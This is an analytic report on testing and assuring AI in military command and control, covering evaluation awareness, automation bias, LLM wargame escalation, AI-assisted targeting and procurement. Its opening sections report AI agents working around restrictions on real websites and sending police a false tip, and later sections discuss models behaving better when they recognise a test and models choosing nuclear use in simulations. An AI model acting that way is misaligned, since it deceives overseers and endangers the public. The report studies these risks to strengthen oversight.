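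Anthropic (October 2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported another group of incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

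These incidents cast doubt on the assumption that testers know what a system is connected to. Several companies with skilled staff and strong reasons to be careful were wrong about this. A military test range with old networks, several contractors and allied guests could easily make the same mistake, and an agent there might have access to more dangerous equipment.

They also show that telling a model it is in a simulation does not keep its actions harmless. Armed forces would regularly give agents such messages during exercises. If an agent's instructions still described an exercise when a real crisis began, it might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

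The incidents do not show how often such failures occur, because the companies have not published comparable counts of all the runs in which they could have happened. In the cybersecurity cases, the testers had asked the models to break into systems, so these cases are poor evidence that a model would attack someone unprompted. The companies found and reported the incidents, which supports keeping and checking records, though a two-month delay would be far too long in a crisis.

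### What METR's review found

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models resembles an assurance case. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. The report argues from these claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

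The evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

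Why the reviewers agreed matters more to a military buyer than the fact that they agreed. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, that conclusion may no longer hold once a more capable version arrives. Under the Pentagon's rule of deploying new models within 30 days, the new version could arrive before anyone has reviewed the safety argument for the previous one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. They assessed the risk of catastrophe from a company's models and did not assess how accurate those models would be in a headquarters, where a model that poses little risk of catastrophic misalignment can still summarize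 intelligence badly.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on those tests.

### Models that recognize a test

A test is a poor guide to how a system will behave in service if the system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. A language model could do the same without being programmed to, because its training data may include descriptions of many tests and it may have learned in training that certain situations reward good behavior.

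Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This ability matters if models behave differently in tests and in real use. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of an evaluation than when they were not.

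Those experiments used models that are now old, and comparable public figures for the models of late 2026 are scarce. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Conversely, in the company's cybersecurity incidents, models mistook real systems for part of a test.

If an agent can recognize tests, even a large set of trials can provide little evidence about how it will behave in service. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without breaking a rule, but it recognizes 900 of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 runs provide evidence about its behavior in service, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 runs counted. Testers cannot make this correction unless they know which runs the agent recognized.

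A force can make tests harder for a model to recognize by replaying recorded operations, with their dull stretches and garbled messages, instead of writing neat scenarios. It can also compare the model's behavior in tests with logs of its behavior in service. Neither method is conclusive, because some situations, such as an incoming nuclear attack, may look like an exercise to any model that has seen only exercises.

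### Narrower claims that evidence can support

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim about an agent, such as that it keeps an accurate picture of the sea around a task group. They do not conclude that agents are untestable, and they think the record might support narrower claims, provided that the methods behind those claims mature.

A narrower claim about the naval agent might cover one sea area, eight named sensors and no other agents. Within those limits, the agent would report at least 95% of surface contacts within ten minutes and label every inference as an inference. It would have no way to send orders. The approval would lapse after 60 days, or earlier if the agent's behavior changed by more than an agreed amount.

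The first part of this claim is a bounded envelope, meaning a list of the conditions in which the system may operate. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Testers then sample situations from that list and can say how much of it they have covered. Such a list is harder to write for command and control, because an enemy will try to create situations that are not on it. The agent or its crew also has to notice when the agent has left the envelope.

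Checking every step the agent took would reveal whether it had labeled its inferences. Testers record each step, including which sensors the agent queried and what it stored, and judge these steps as well as the final picture. People cannot read thousands of such records, so developers often use another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues report that, in the first such benchmark with expert labels, no model judged every type of task well. Rewording the instructions changed some verdicts. In another study, altering an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Such judges can help people choose which records to read, but they should not certify a system.

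Enforced limits, like those in runtime assurance, do not depend on the agent's good behavior. But they work only for rules that a program can check, such as "send nothing outside the ship", and nobody can yet write "follow the commander's intent" in that form.

Testers measure run-to-run variation by repeating the same assignment with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent reports between 93 and 98 of 100 contacts in these runs, a result of 94 next month is no sign of change, but a result of 80 is. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the claimed effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between each design's own runs. Anyone who chose among those designs by their results might have picked one that did best by chance.

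Letting test evidence expire deals with drift. The navy could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, regularly give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. A growing difference would trigger a new review even if nobody had updated the software. The copy has to stay frozen because a monitor with a shifting baseline can miss slow deterioration. Somebody also has to be responsible for withdrawing the agent when its approval lapses, or operators will go on using it.

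Systems made of several agents need further evidence. Testers can plant a known error in one agent's message and see how far it spreads. They should also reopen the approval whenever an agent joins or leaves. They need to check that corrections spread too. If a ship withdraws a report of a submarine, the agents must remove the report and every summary and plan that relied on it, quickly enough for the commander to use the correction.

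Most of these methods are new, and researchers have not shown that they work in command and control. Together they would also give a force much less than it wanted from agents, which are attractive largely because they can handle situations that nobody listed. A commander under pressure might also let an agent exceed its narrow limits. Even so, the approach is better than accepting the broad claim or refusing every use. A narrow claim about fuel deliveries can be wrong without killing anyone, and testers will learn from its failures how far they can trust such claims.

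### What would settle lethal and nuclear uses

The first step is to test whether narrow claims about an agent predict its behavior. A force could choose 20 agents in low-risk work, such as logistics, and have testers predict each one's error rate, the range of its behavior and when the evidence would become outdated. After six months, an independent team would compare the predictions with the logs and a hand-checked sample of cases. If most of the agents stayed within their predicted limits, the reply to the skeptics would have evidence behind it as well as reasoning. The force would have no basis for making similar claims about weapons if many agents left those limits before their approvals expired.

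If such a study gives good results for autonomous weapons that attack missiles, ships or radars, testers could follow it with live trials that include decoys, jamming and civilian traffic. They can build many realistic targets and can usually establish whether the weapon chose the right one. Narrow claims might well be enough for these weapons, as long as enforced limits confine each weapon to a defined area and period.

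Weapons that target people would have to pass a much harder trial. Actors would play civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers who surrender late or ambiguously, while others tried to deceive the software. Trained soldiers would judge the same scenes under time pressure. If the software missed more surrenders than the soldiers did, that would strongly support the ICRC's ban. If it missed fewer, the ICRC's legal argument would be weaker, though a staged trial is a poor substitute for battle. Either way, governments would still have to use political judgment to settle the concerns about police use and the spread of the weapons.

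Testing can do more to rule out a system for nuclear use than to approve it. A program that assessed the threat of attack once a day for ten years without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate of about one every three years, according to the sample-size formula. Those ten years also would not include the conditions that matter most, because there is no record of a real nuclear attack to show what the data would look like, and better test methods would not supply one.

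Testers could still examine the narrower question of whether an AI system makes false warnings more likely to reach a leader as fact. In repeated exercises, they could plant the same false report in headquarters with and without the system. If more of the reports reached the leader as fact with the system, the government should remove it from the warning chain. If fewer did, the system might be useful for checking reports against other sensors. That result would not justify letting it recommend a launch, because no exercise can establish how often it would wrongly recommend one.

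## Whether people can catch errors in a crisis

All sides in this dispute rely on a person to stop a false warning or a mistaken strike that every other safeguard has missed. Test results for agents are also based on the assumption that an operator can supervise the agents. In a crisis, the operator may have only minutes and little information beyond what the system provides.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

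A system can meet its specification and still mislead its operators. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks it makes when there is no attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 10,000. In a million checks there will be 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. The other 999,900 checks will produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

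99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

An officer who knows only that the system is "99% accurate" could easily mistake an alarm for near proof of an attack. The alarm does make an attack about 100 times more likely than before, which is a good reason to check other sensors, but not to fire.

An alarm is more likely to be right when relations are bad. If the prior chance of attack rises to 1 in 100, half of all alarms are right. Testing can't measure that prior chance, so officers have to estimate it, and those who already expect an attack may take a false alarm as confirmation.

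A second sensor with the same error rates would help a great deal. If the two sensors fail independently, an alarm from both in the peacetime case would be right about half the time. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds, and a second satellite of the same design might have made the same mistake. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

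Accuracy alone is a poor measure for operators, as it is for models, so test criteria should also include the share of alarms that must be real at the expected frequency of attack. For half of the alarms to be real in the peacetime case, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. To show this, testers would need about 30,000 checks without a false alarm, according to the sample-size formula.

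### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. It can recommend that the crew fire, or in automatic mode it can fire by itself unless the crew stops it.

On March 23 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder but got no reply, probably because its power supply had failed. Their main communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not see the wider air picture. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

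A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognizing false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

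The next day, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. On April 2, another battery's software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's later account, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

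A Defense Science Board task force later pointed out that Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report, resulted in two shootdowns that killed three people.

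John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, wrote that operational tests before the war had already revealed misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the fault, and nobody warned the crews about it in training, although they were the last safeguard against it.

### Experiments on people who receive advice

Investigators can seldom tell what an operator would have done without the machine, but experimenters can find out by recording a person's answer before and after the machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

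Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still undergoing tests, and whether its advice was right.

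In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer, including those who were already right.

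Rejecting correct information can be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew believed a fighter was descending toward them.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that tests were still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response supports giving operators test results, since future officers seem to use them. It also shows how a misleading label could do harm, because the "extensively tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong just as often as the others.

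The experiment may understate automation bias in military use. Its advisers were wrong about half the time, but people tend to make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also could not detect the other form of the bias, failing to act because the machine gave no alert. And the cadets were volunteers looking at pictures, with no enemy, commander or tired colleagues.

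### Language models in simulated crises

A staff officer who asks a language model for advice in a crisis has no picture of an aircraft to check the answer against, so researchers have looked at what the models recommend. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation, using models that are now long out of date, in which eight model-run nations went through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

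In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

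GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation had randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme action to represent an accident. Its opponent saw only the action, as a rival state would after a real malfunction. Twenty-one games are too few for precise rates, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

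The newest large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used simpler questions and many more repetitions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, were to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Less than 2% of any model's answers were to use them.

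The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would see this disagreement only by asking several times. Even consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 8% or 23% is more than experts would choose. Their multiple-choice format also left out some of the most sensible responses to a doubtful warning, such as asking for more information. They cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as human business students. This is a better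 design, but the students had no experience of military crises. Developers have released newer models than those in Payne's games or the benchmark. Neither study tested whether a person receiving such advice would notice what was wrong with it.

### Target selection in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Claude, the language model that Central Command used through Maven, is only one part of that system.

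The pace of targeting is fairly well established. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used the software to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The 5,000 figure is the system's daily capacity, not the number of targets US forces struck in a day.

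Much less is known about the human review. The military says commanders always make the final decision, but it has not said how long they spend on each one. If 100 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day, they could spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets but only about 14 minutes on each of 5,000. Planners may have examined many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had more time. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check targets is eroding. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the same concern at a Washington hearing in September.

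On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175, most of them children. By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from the news site Semafor, reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

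AI's role in the strike is uncertain, and no published official finding attributes the strike to AI. Semafor's sources blamed people and old information. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found excessive trust in AI, outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite imagery (Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) summarizes the report in Russian). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Its account deserves to be taken seriously because it relies on officials involved in the review. But the Pentagon had still not published its findings by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

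A careful officer could have missed this mistake. If the database listed the site as military and the officer checked Maven's recommendation only against that database, the check would have repeated the error. An independent check would have required a recent image or a public map. Mistaken strikes also happened before Maven had this role. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Faster targeting can still make such mistakes more common, because forces act on more old records before anyone has reviewed them.

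The Pentagon also had fewer people to do that work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a program that called for real-time maps of where civilians were. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant the department developed to speed up the remaining staff's work.

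One terrible case does not show how often targeting failed across 13,000 strikes. The Pentagon has not published an error rate, but a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 mistaken strikes. Older Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those data have little bearing on Minab, where the reported problem was an old record, not a failure to recognize a building.

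### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps people catch errors. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they also identified more aircraft correctly in practice and were not randomly assigned to West Point, so training may not explain the difference. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey provided more direct evidence in 2008 with students who ran a simulated life-support system. Students who had seen the automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Armed forces could do the same by designing crews' drills around faults that testers have already found, which the Army failed to do with Patriot.

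Showing users how uncertain a system is can also help. In a 2006 simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw continually updated confidence figures for an icing aid stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The figures have to match the system's real accuracy, which is harder to achieve for a language model giving political advice. At Minab, software could have assigned high confidence to a record that was years out of date. Targeting displays should therefore show when someone last verified the information and from what source.

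The evidence for slower procedures comes mainly from accidents. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may die. Delay is much less dangerous when the target is a building, which can be struck later. Forces could therefore require a fresh image and a second reviewer for fixed targets without slowing their defenses against missiles.

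An extra confirmation step can become a formality. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Federal investigators found that the software had asked the employee to confirm the alert, but it used the same wording for tests and real warnings. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. It then began requiring a second person to approve alerts. Such a rule works best if the second person checks a different source, such as the military command that tracks missiles.

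Software might provide some of these independent checks. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Central Command has reportedly expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike. No public test shows whether this catches more errors, and it will catch few if the checking software uses the same outdated database.

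Researchers have also published little on how experienced officers, working in teams and under real pressure, handle advice from current language models. Armed forces could learn something about this from their own records by measuring how often operators reject advice, but the overall rate does not show whether they reject the right advice. A headquarters that rejects 30 of 1,000 recommendations might catch only ten of 40 wrong ones, missing three-quarters of the errors and rejecting 20 sound recommendations. Another headquarters with the same rejection rate might catch every error.

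Supervisors can only tell these cases apart if they include some recommendations they know are wrong. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans and recording whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could do the same with false targets, as long as a separate lock prevented anyone from firing at them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published results from any such test of the officers who approved targets in Iran.

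## How the three practices depend on one another

Planting false targets to test officers requires all three practices. Testers count the misses, security engineers build the lock, and someone passes the results to the people who train the next watch. Most assurance work is similar, because each practice depends on information available only through the others.

### One system from requirement to retirement

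In a hypothetical example, a navy buys an AI assistant for a headquarters that tracks every ship in a busy strait. The assistant combines radar, satellite images, reports from an allied navy and a commercial feed of transponder broadcasts, in which ships identify themselves. It names each contact or, if the evidence is too weak, marks it "unidentified". The navy prefers that label to a guess, because an officer who sees a name is unlikely to check it.

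| Stage | Claim | Evidence from tests | Condition that secure design guarantees | Information that someone passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At most 1 in 100 names is wrong, and at most 1 in 4 contacts stays unidentified. | Officers try a mock-up and confirm that they can work within these limits. | The assistant can read its sources but cannot send orders. | Commanders tell the developer which mistakes would do the most harm. |
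| Data | The recordings resemble real traffic in the strait. | Analysts compare them with a separate month of traffic. | Cryptographic hashes reveal any later change to a recording. | Suppliers tell the navy where their data originally came from. |
| Training | The model marks weakly supported contacts "unidentified". | On 400 withheld contacts, it names 320 correctly and leaves 80 unidentified. | The developer cannot reach the withheld contacts. | The developer tells the testers about known weaknesses. |
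| Integration | No name appears without two independent sources. | Testers try to get false names onto the screen. | A separate program, which the model cannot alter, enforces the rule. | The navy's data staff tell engineers which sources share an origin. |
| Fielding | Officers notice wrong names and can switch naming off. | Exercises with planted errors measure how long this takes. | Nobody can edit the logs. | Officers report suspicious names to the developer and other users. |
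| Updates | The new version is no worse than the old one for any type of ship. | Testers repeat the old tests and add new ones. | The headquarters installs only signed versions and keeps the previous one. | The developer lists the changes and the data used for retraining. |
| Retirement | No other system still relies on the assistant. | Staff switch it off for a week and see what stops working. | Engineers delete the model and cancel its access. | The navy gives its test records to the team building the successor. |

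The requirement limits the share of contacts left unidentified as well as the error rate, because an assistant that marked every contact "unidentified" would never give a wrong name. The assistant named 320 of the 400 contacts, all correctly, which by the sample-size formula puts its error rate below about 0.9%. It left the other 80 unidentified, so the true share of unidentified contacts is probably below 24%. Both figures are within the limits.

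The test results would mean little without security by design and information sharing. A developer with access to the contacts withheld for testing could have fitted the model to them. If a supplier had not mentioned that its recordings all came from one quiet month, analysts might have thought them typical.

The security measures also depend on information sharing. The two-source rule stops an attacker who has corrupted one source, but only if the second source is independent of the first. Engineers cannot determine whether the sources are independent by inspecting the program that enforces the rule, so somebody who knows where the data come from has to tell them.

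### A corrupted feed

Suppose that a year later, on March 24, a patrol aircraft from the allied navy photographs a tanker that the transponder feed shows as a fishing boat. The ally investigates and finds that since March 3 somebody has been swapping the identities of some ships in the feed. Both navies buy the feed from the same company, so the ally calls the headquarters.

The two-source rule should have kept the false names off the screen. It failed because the second source was often the ally's reports, and the ally had begun taking ships' names from the same feed, so the two sources were often not independent. Nobody had told the navy's engineers about the change.

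The watch officer disconnects the feed at once. The navy then has to work out which test results still apply:

- The test on 400 contacts used recordings from before March 3, so it still describes the assistant with an intact feed. But 240 of the 320 correct names depended on the feed. Without it, the assistant names only 80 contacts in 400 and leaves 80% unidentified, far above the limit of one in four. Eighty correct names also show only that the error rate is below about 3.7%, so neither claim holds for the restricted system.
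- The attack tests lapse, because the testers had assumed that the sources were independent.
- The tests of the latest update, installed on March 17, lapse too. The developer had retrained the model on tracks that included 11 days of corrupted data, and some of the test contacts came from the same days. The model may have learned false identities, and the tests would have rewarded it for repeating them.
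- The measurements of how quickly officers can switch naming off still hold, because they do not depend on the feed.

The watch officers and their commander need to know first, since they may be about to act on a false name. Other units that use the assistant and every headquarters that received its picture need to know next. The developer and the testers need the dates and the affected data. The company that sells the feed has to repair it, though investigators may first want to check whether the culprit works there. If a patrol has already stopped the wrong ship because of a false name, diplomats may have to explain this to another government.

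Engineers return to the model from before March 17. They also have to delete the names the assistant has stored since March 3 and any conclusions drawn from them, and remove the corrupted tracks from the training data. The older version lacks the security repairs in the March 17 update, so engineers have to reinstall those separately and test the combination.

A watch officer should be able to stop the assistant without anyone's approval, but only the authority that accepted the original assurance case should be able to return it to full use, advised by testers who do not work for the developer. The authority might allow the restricted version sooner. To support the 1-in-100 claim without the feed, testers need 219 more correct names and no errors, so they must check about 1,100 more contacts. This takes about a week if 150 ships pass through the strait each day. The authority would still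 have to decide whether an assistant that leaves four in five contacts unidentified is worth using.

### The claims-based framework and the British rules

Kapusta and colleagues would put the whole example into one argument. The top claim is that the assistant will do what the navy intends without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as those in the table, and agrees in advance what evidence each one needs and who will review it. An assurance plan sets out how the navy will monitor the system, control its versions and handle incidents. The system counts as assured only once its stakeholders accept the case for the top claim.

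Once the system is in service, they would have the navy reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever somebody identifies a risk that may not have been foreseen. The ally's call would therefore start a reassessment even though nobody at the headquarters had changed the software.

A single argument also helps specialists notice when they are discussing the same event in different terms. Security staff would call the corrupted feed an exploit, for example, while safety engineers would call it a hazard. Kapusta and colleagues expect the framework to save time too, because developers currently repeat tests or rewrite reports for each office that must approve a system.

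The framework is a proposal, and its developers have not reported a trial showing that it makes programs faster or safer. They leave each organization to set acceptable risk levels, choose test methods and assign responsibilities, so a team could follow every step and still accept an error rate that is too high. They also acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the framework.

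The UK Ministry of Defence is more specific about who is responsible. Each of its main organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use on a five-level scale. An organization can approve minor and moderate risks itself, while major risks go to a defense-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must take it out of use until somebody "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. This rule largely determines who may put the assistant back into use.

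Two of the British rules are relevant to the corrupted feed. Before British forces use foreign AI or related data, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When a system advises an operator, staff should also identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. If the navy had followed the second rule and kept its records current, it would have discovered that its ally was using the same feed. But the ministry uses "should" for good practice and "must" for duties, so a team could skip this step without breaking the rules.

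Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials rate risks. According to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool made with the defense laboratory Dstl, the ministry's toolkit for these ratings was not publicly available as of July 2025.

### Procurement as the point where the practices meet

The navy's response to the fault also depends on the terms of its contracts. It can return to the earlier model only if someone kept a copy, and it can trace the corrupted tracks only if the developer recorded which data went into each version. Its testers need permission to query the model, and the feed company must be obliged to report tampering. If the contracts omit these points, the navy has to negotiate them during an incident.

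Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argue that states can turn broad principles into duties through procurement, because many of the design choices that determine whether forces can use a system responsibly are made at this stage. They conclude that a buyer must ask whether it needs AI for the task at all, make clear who is responsible for each decision, and keep or oversee an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. A supplier's written promise that its model is reliable does not meet this last requirement.

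They recommend that states write their commitments on responsible AI into their procurement rules and discuss procurement with other states. They also want governments to publish their requirements for suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. This would fill a gap left by Kapusta and colleagues, and suppliers could design for the requirements from the start. But publishing the limits for a particular system could help an enemy. A smuggler who knew that the navy tolerated one unidentified contact in four would know how easily another might go unnoticed. States could publish general standards and keep the figures for each system in its contract.

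SIPRI's researchers also warn that closer cooperation with suppliers may let industry shape what the armed forces ask for. They found it difficult to establish how the states they examined apply their commitments when those states speed up procurement.

Britain illustrates the difficulty. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the Ministry of Defence has not yet translated its duties on monitoring and modification into concrete contract terms. Its standard intellectual property conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents but were not designed for training data or model weights. Since April 2026, software and AI have gone through a fast-track process that is supposed to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. Three months leaves little time to negotiate unfamiliar clauses, so the ministry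 needs to have them ready beforehand.

The ministry has made more progress on testing before purchase. Its AI Model Arena, which compares models against defense benchmarks, began as a pilot in November 2025 and went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. But CSIS notes that there is not yet a defined process for using the results in monitoring after a system enters service. The team watching the maritime assistant for drift might therefore not have the original test figures to compare with.

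### What the US software pathway covers

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for delivering software in short cycles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced two imaginary programs through the pathway's planning phase, one for an AI system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and one for conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. For each, the paper examined whether the pathway and related guidance specified what the program office should write down, who was responsible and when to make a decision.

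They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent in five areas. Only testing earned the top rating for the targeting system, and it did so because the Pentagon's AI office has issued separate advice on AI. A program office that did not find this advice might plan tests suited to ordinary software. The other four areas were only partly covered:

- **Data:** Programs have to plan for data protection and legal rights, but the guidance sets no minimum content for records of origin, labeling quality or dataset versions.
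- **Security and traceability:** The security rules are fairly strong, but no rule clearly requires a record linking each release to its data, model and settings.
- **Life cycle:** A government-wide memorandum covers monitoring and rollback after purchase, but programs get no standard criteria for detecting drift or deciding when to retrain.
- **Human oversight:** The department has principles on accountability and on switching systems off, but the pathway has no required plan or review where officials check that a program has applied them.

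The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that these gaps are specific to AI. They would also have hurt the navy in March, because an office could follow the pathway, produce a good test plan and still be unable to tell which versions of the assistant had been trained on the corrupted tracks. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require programs to describe their datasets in an annex and define in advance what triggers retraining, rollback or a new approval.

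The study examined documents, so it cannot show how often real programs fail for these reasons. A capable office may fill the gaps on its own. One analyst assigned all the ratings. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier, before Congress required the new AI security framework, which may close part of the traceability gap once the department puts it into contracts.

### Where the practices conflict

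The practices can also conflict. After the ally's call, the navy could warn every user of the feed but restrict the technical details, in case they reach whoever corrupted the data. Users who received only the warning would then have to check every name they had stored from the feed. If three other navies had each stored 200 names a day for three weeks, they would have 12,600 names to check between them, even if only a few dozen were false.

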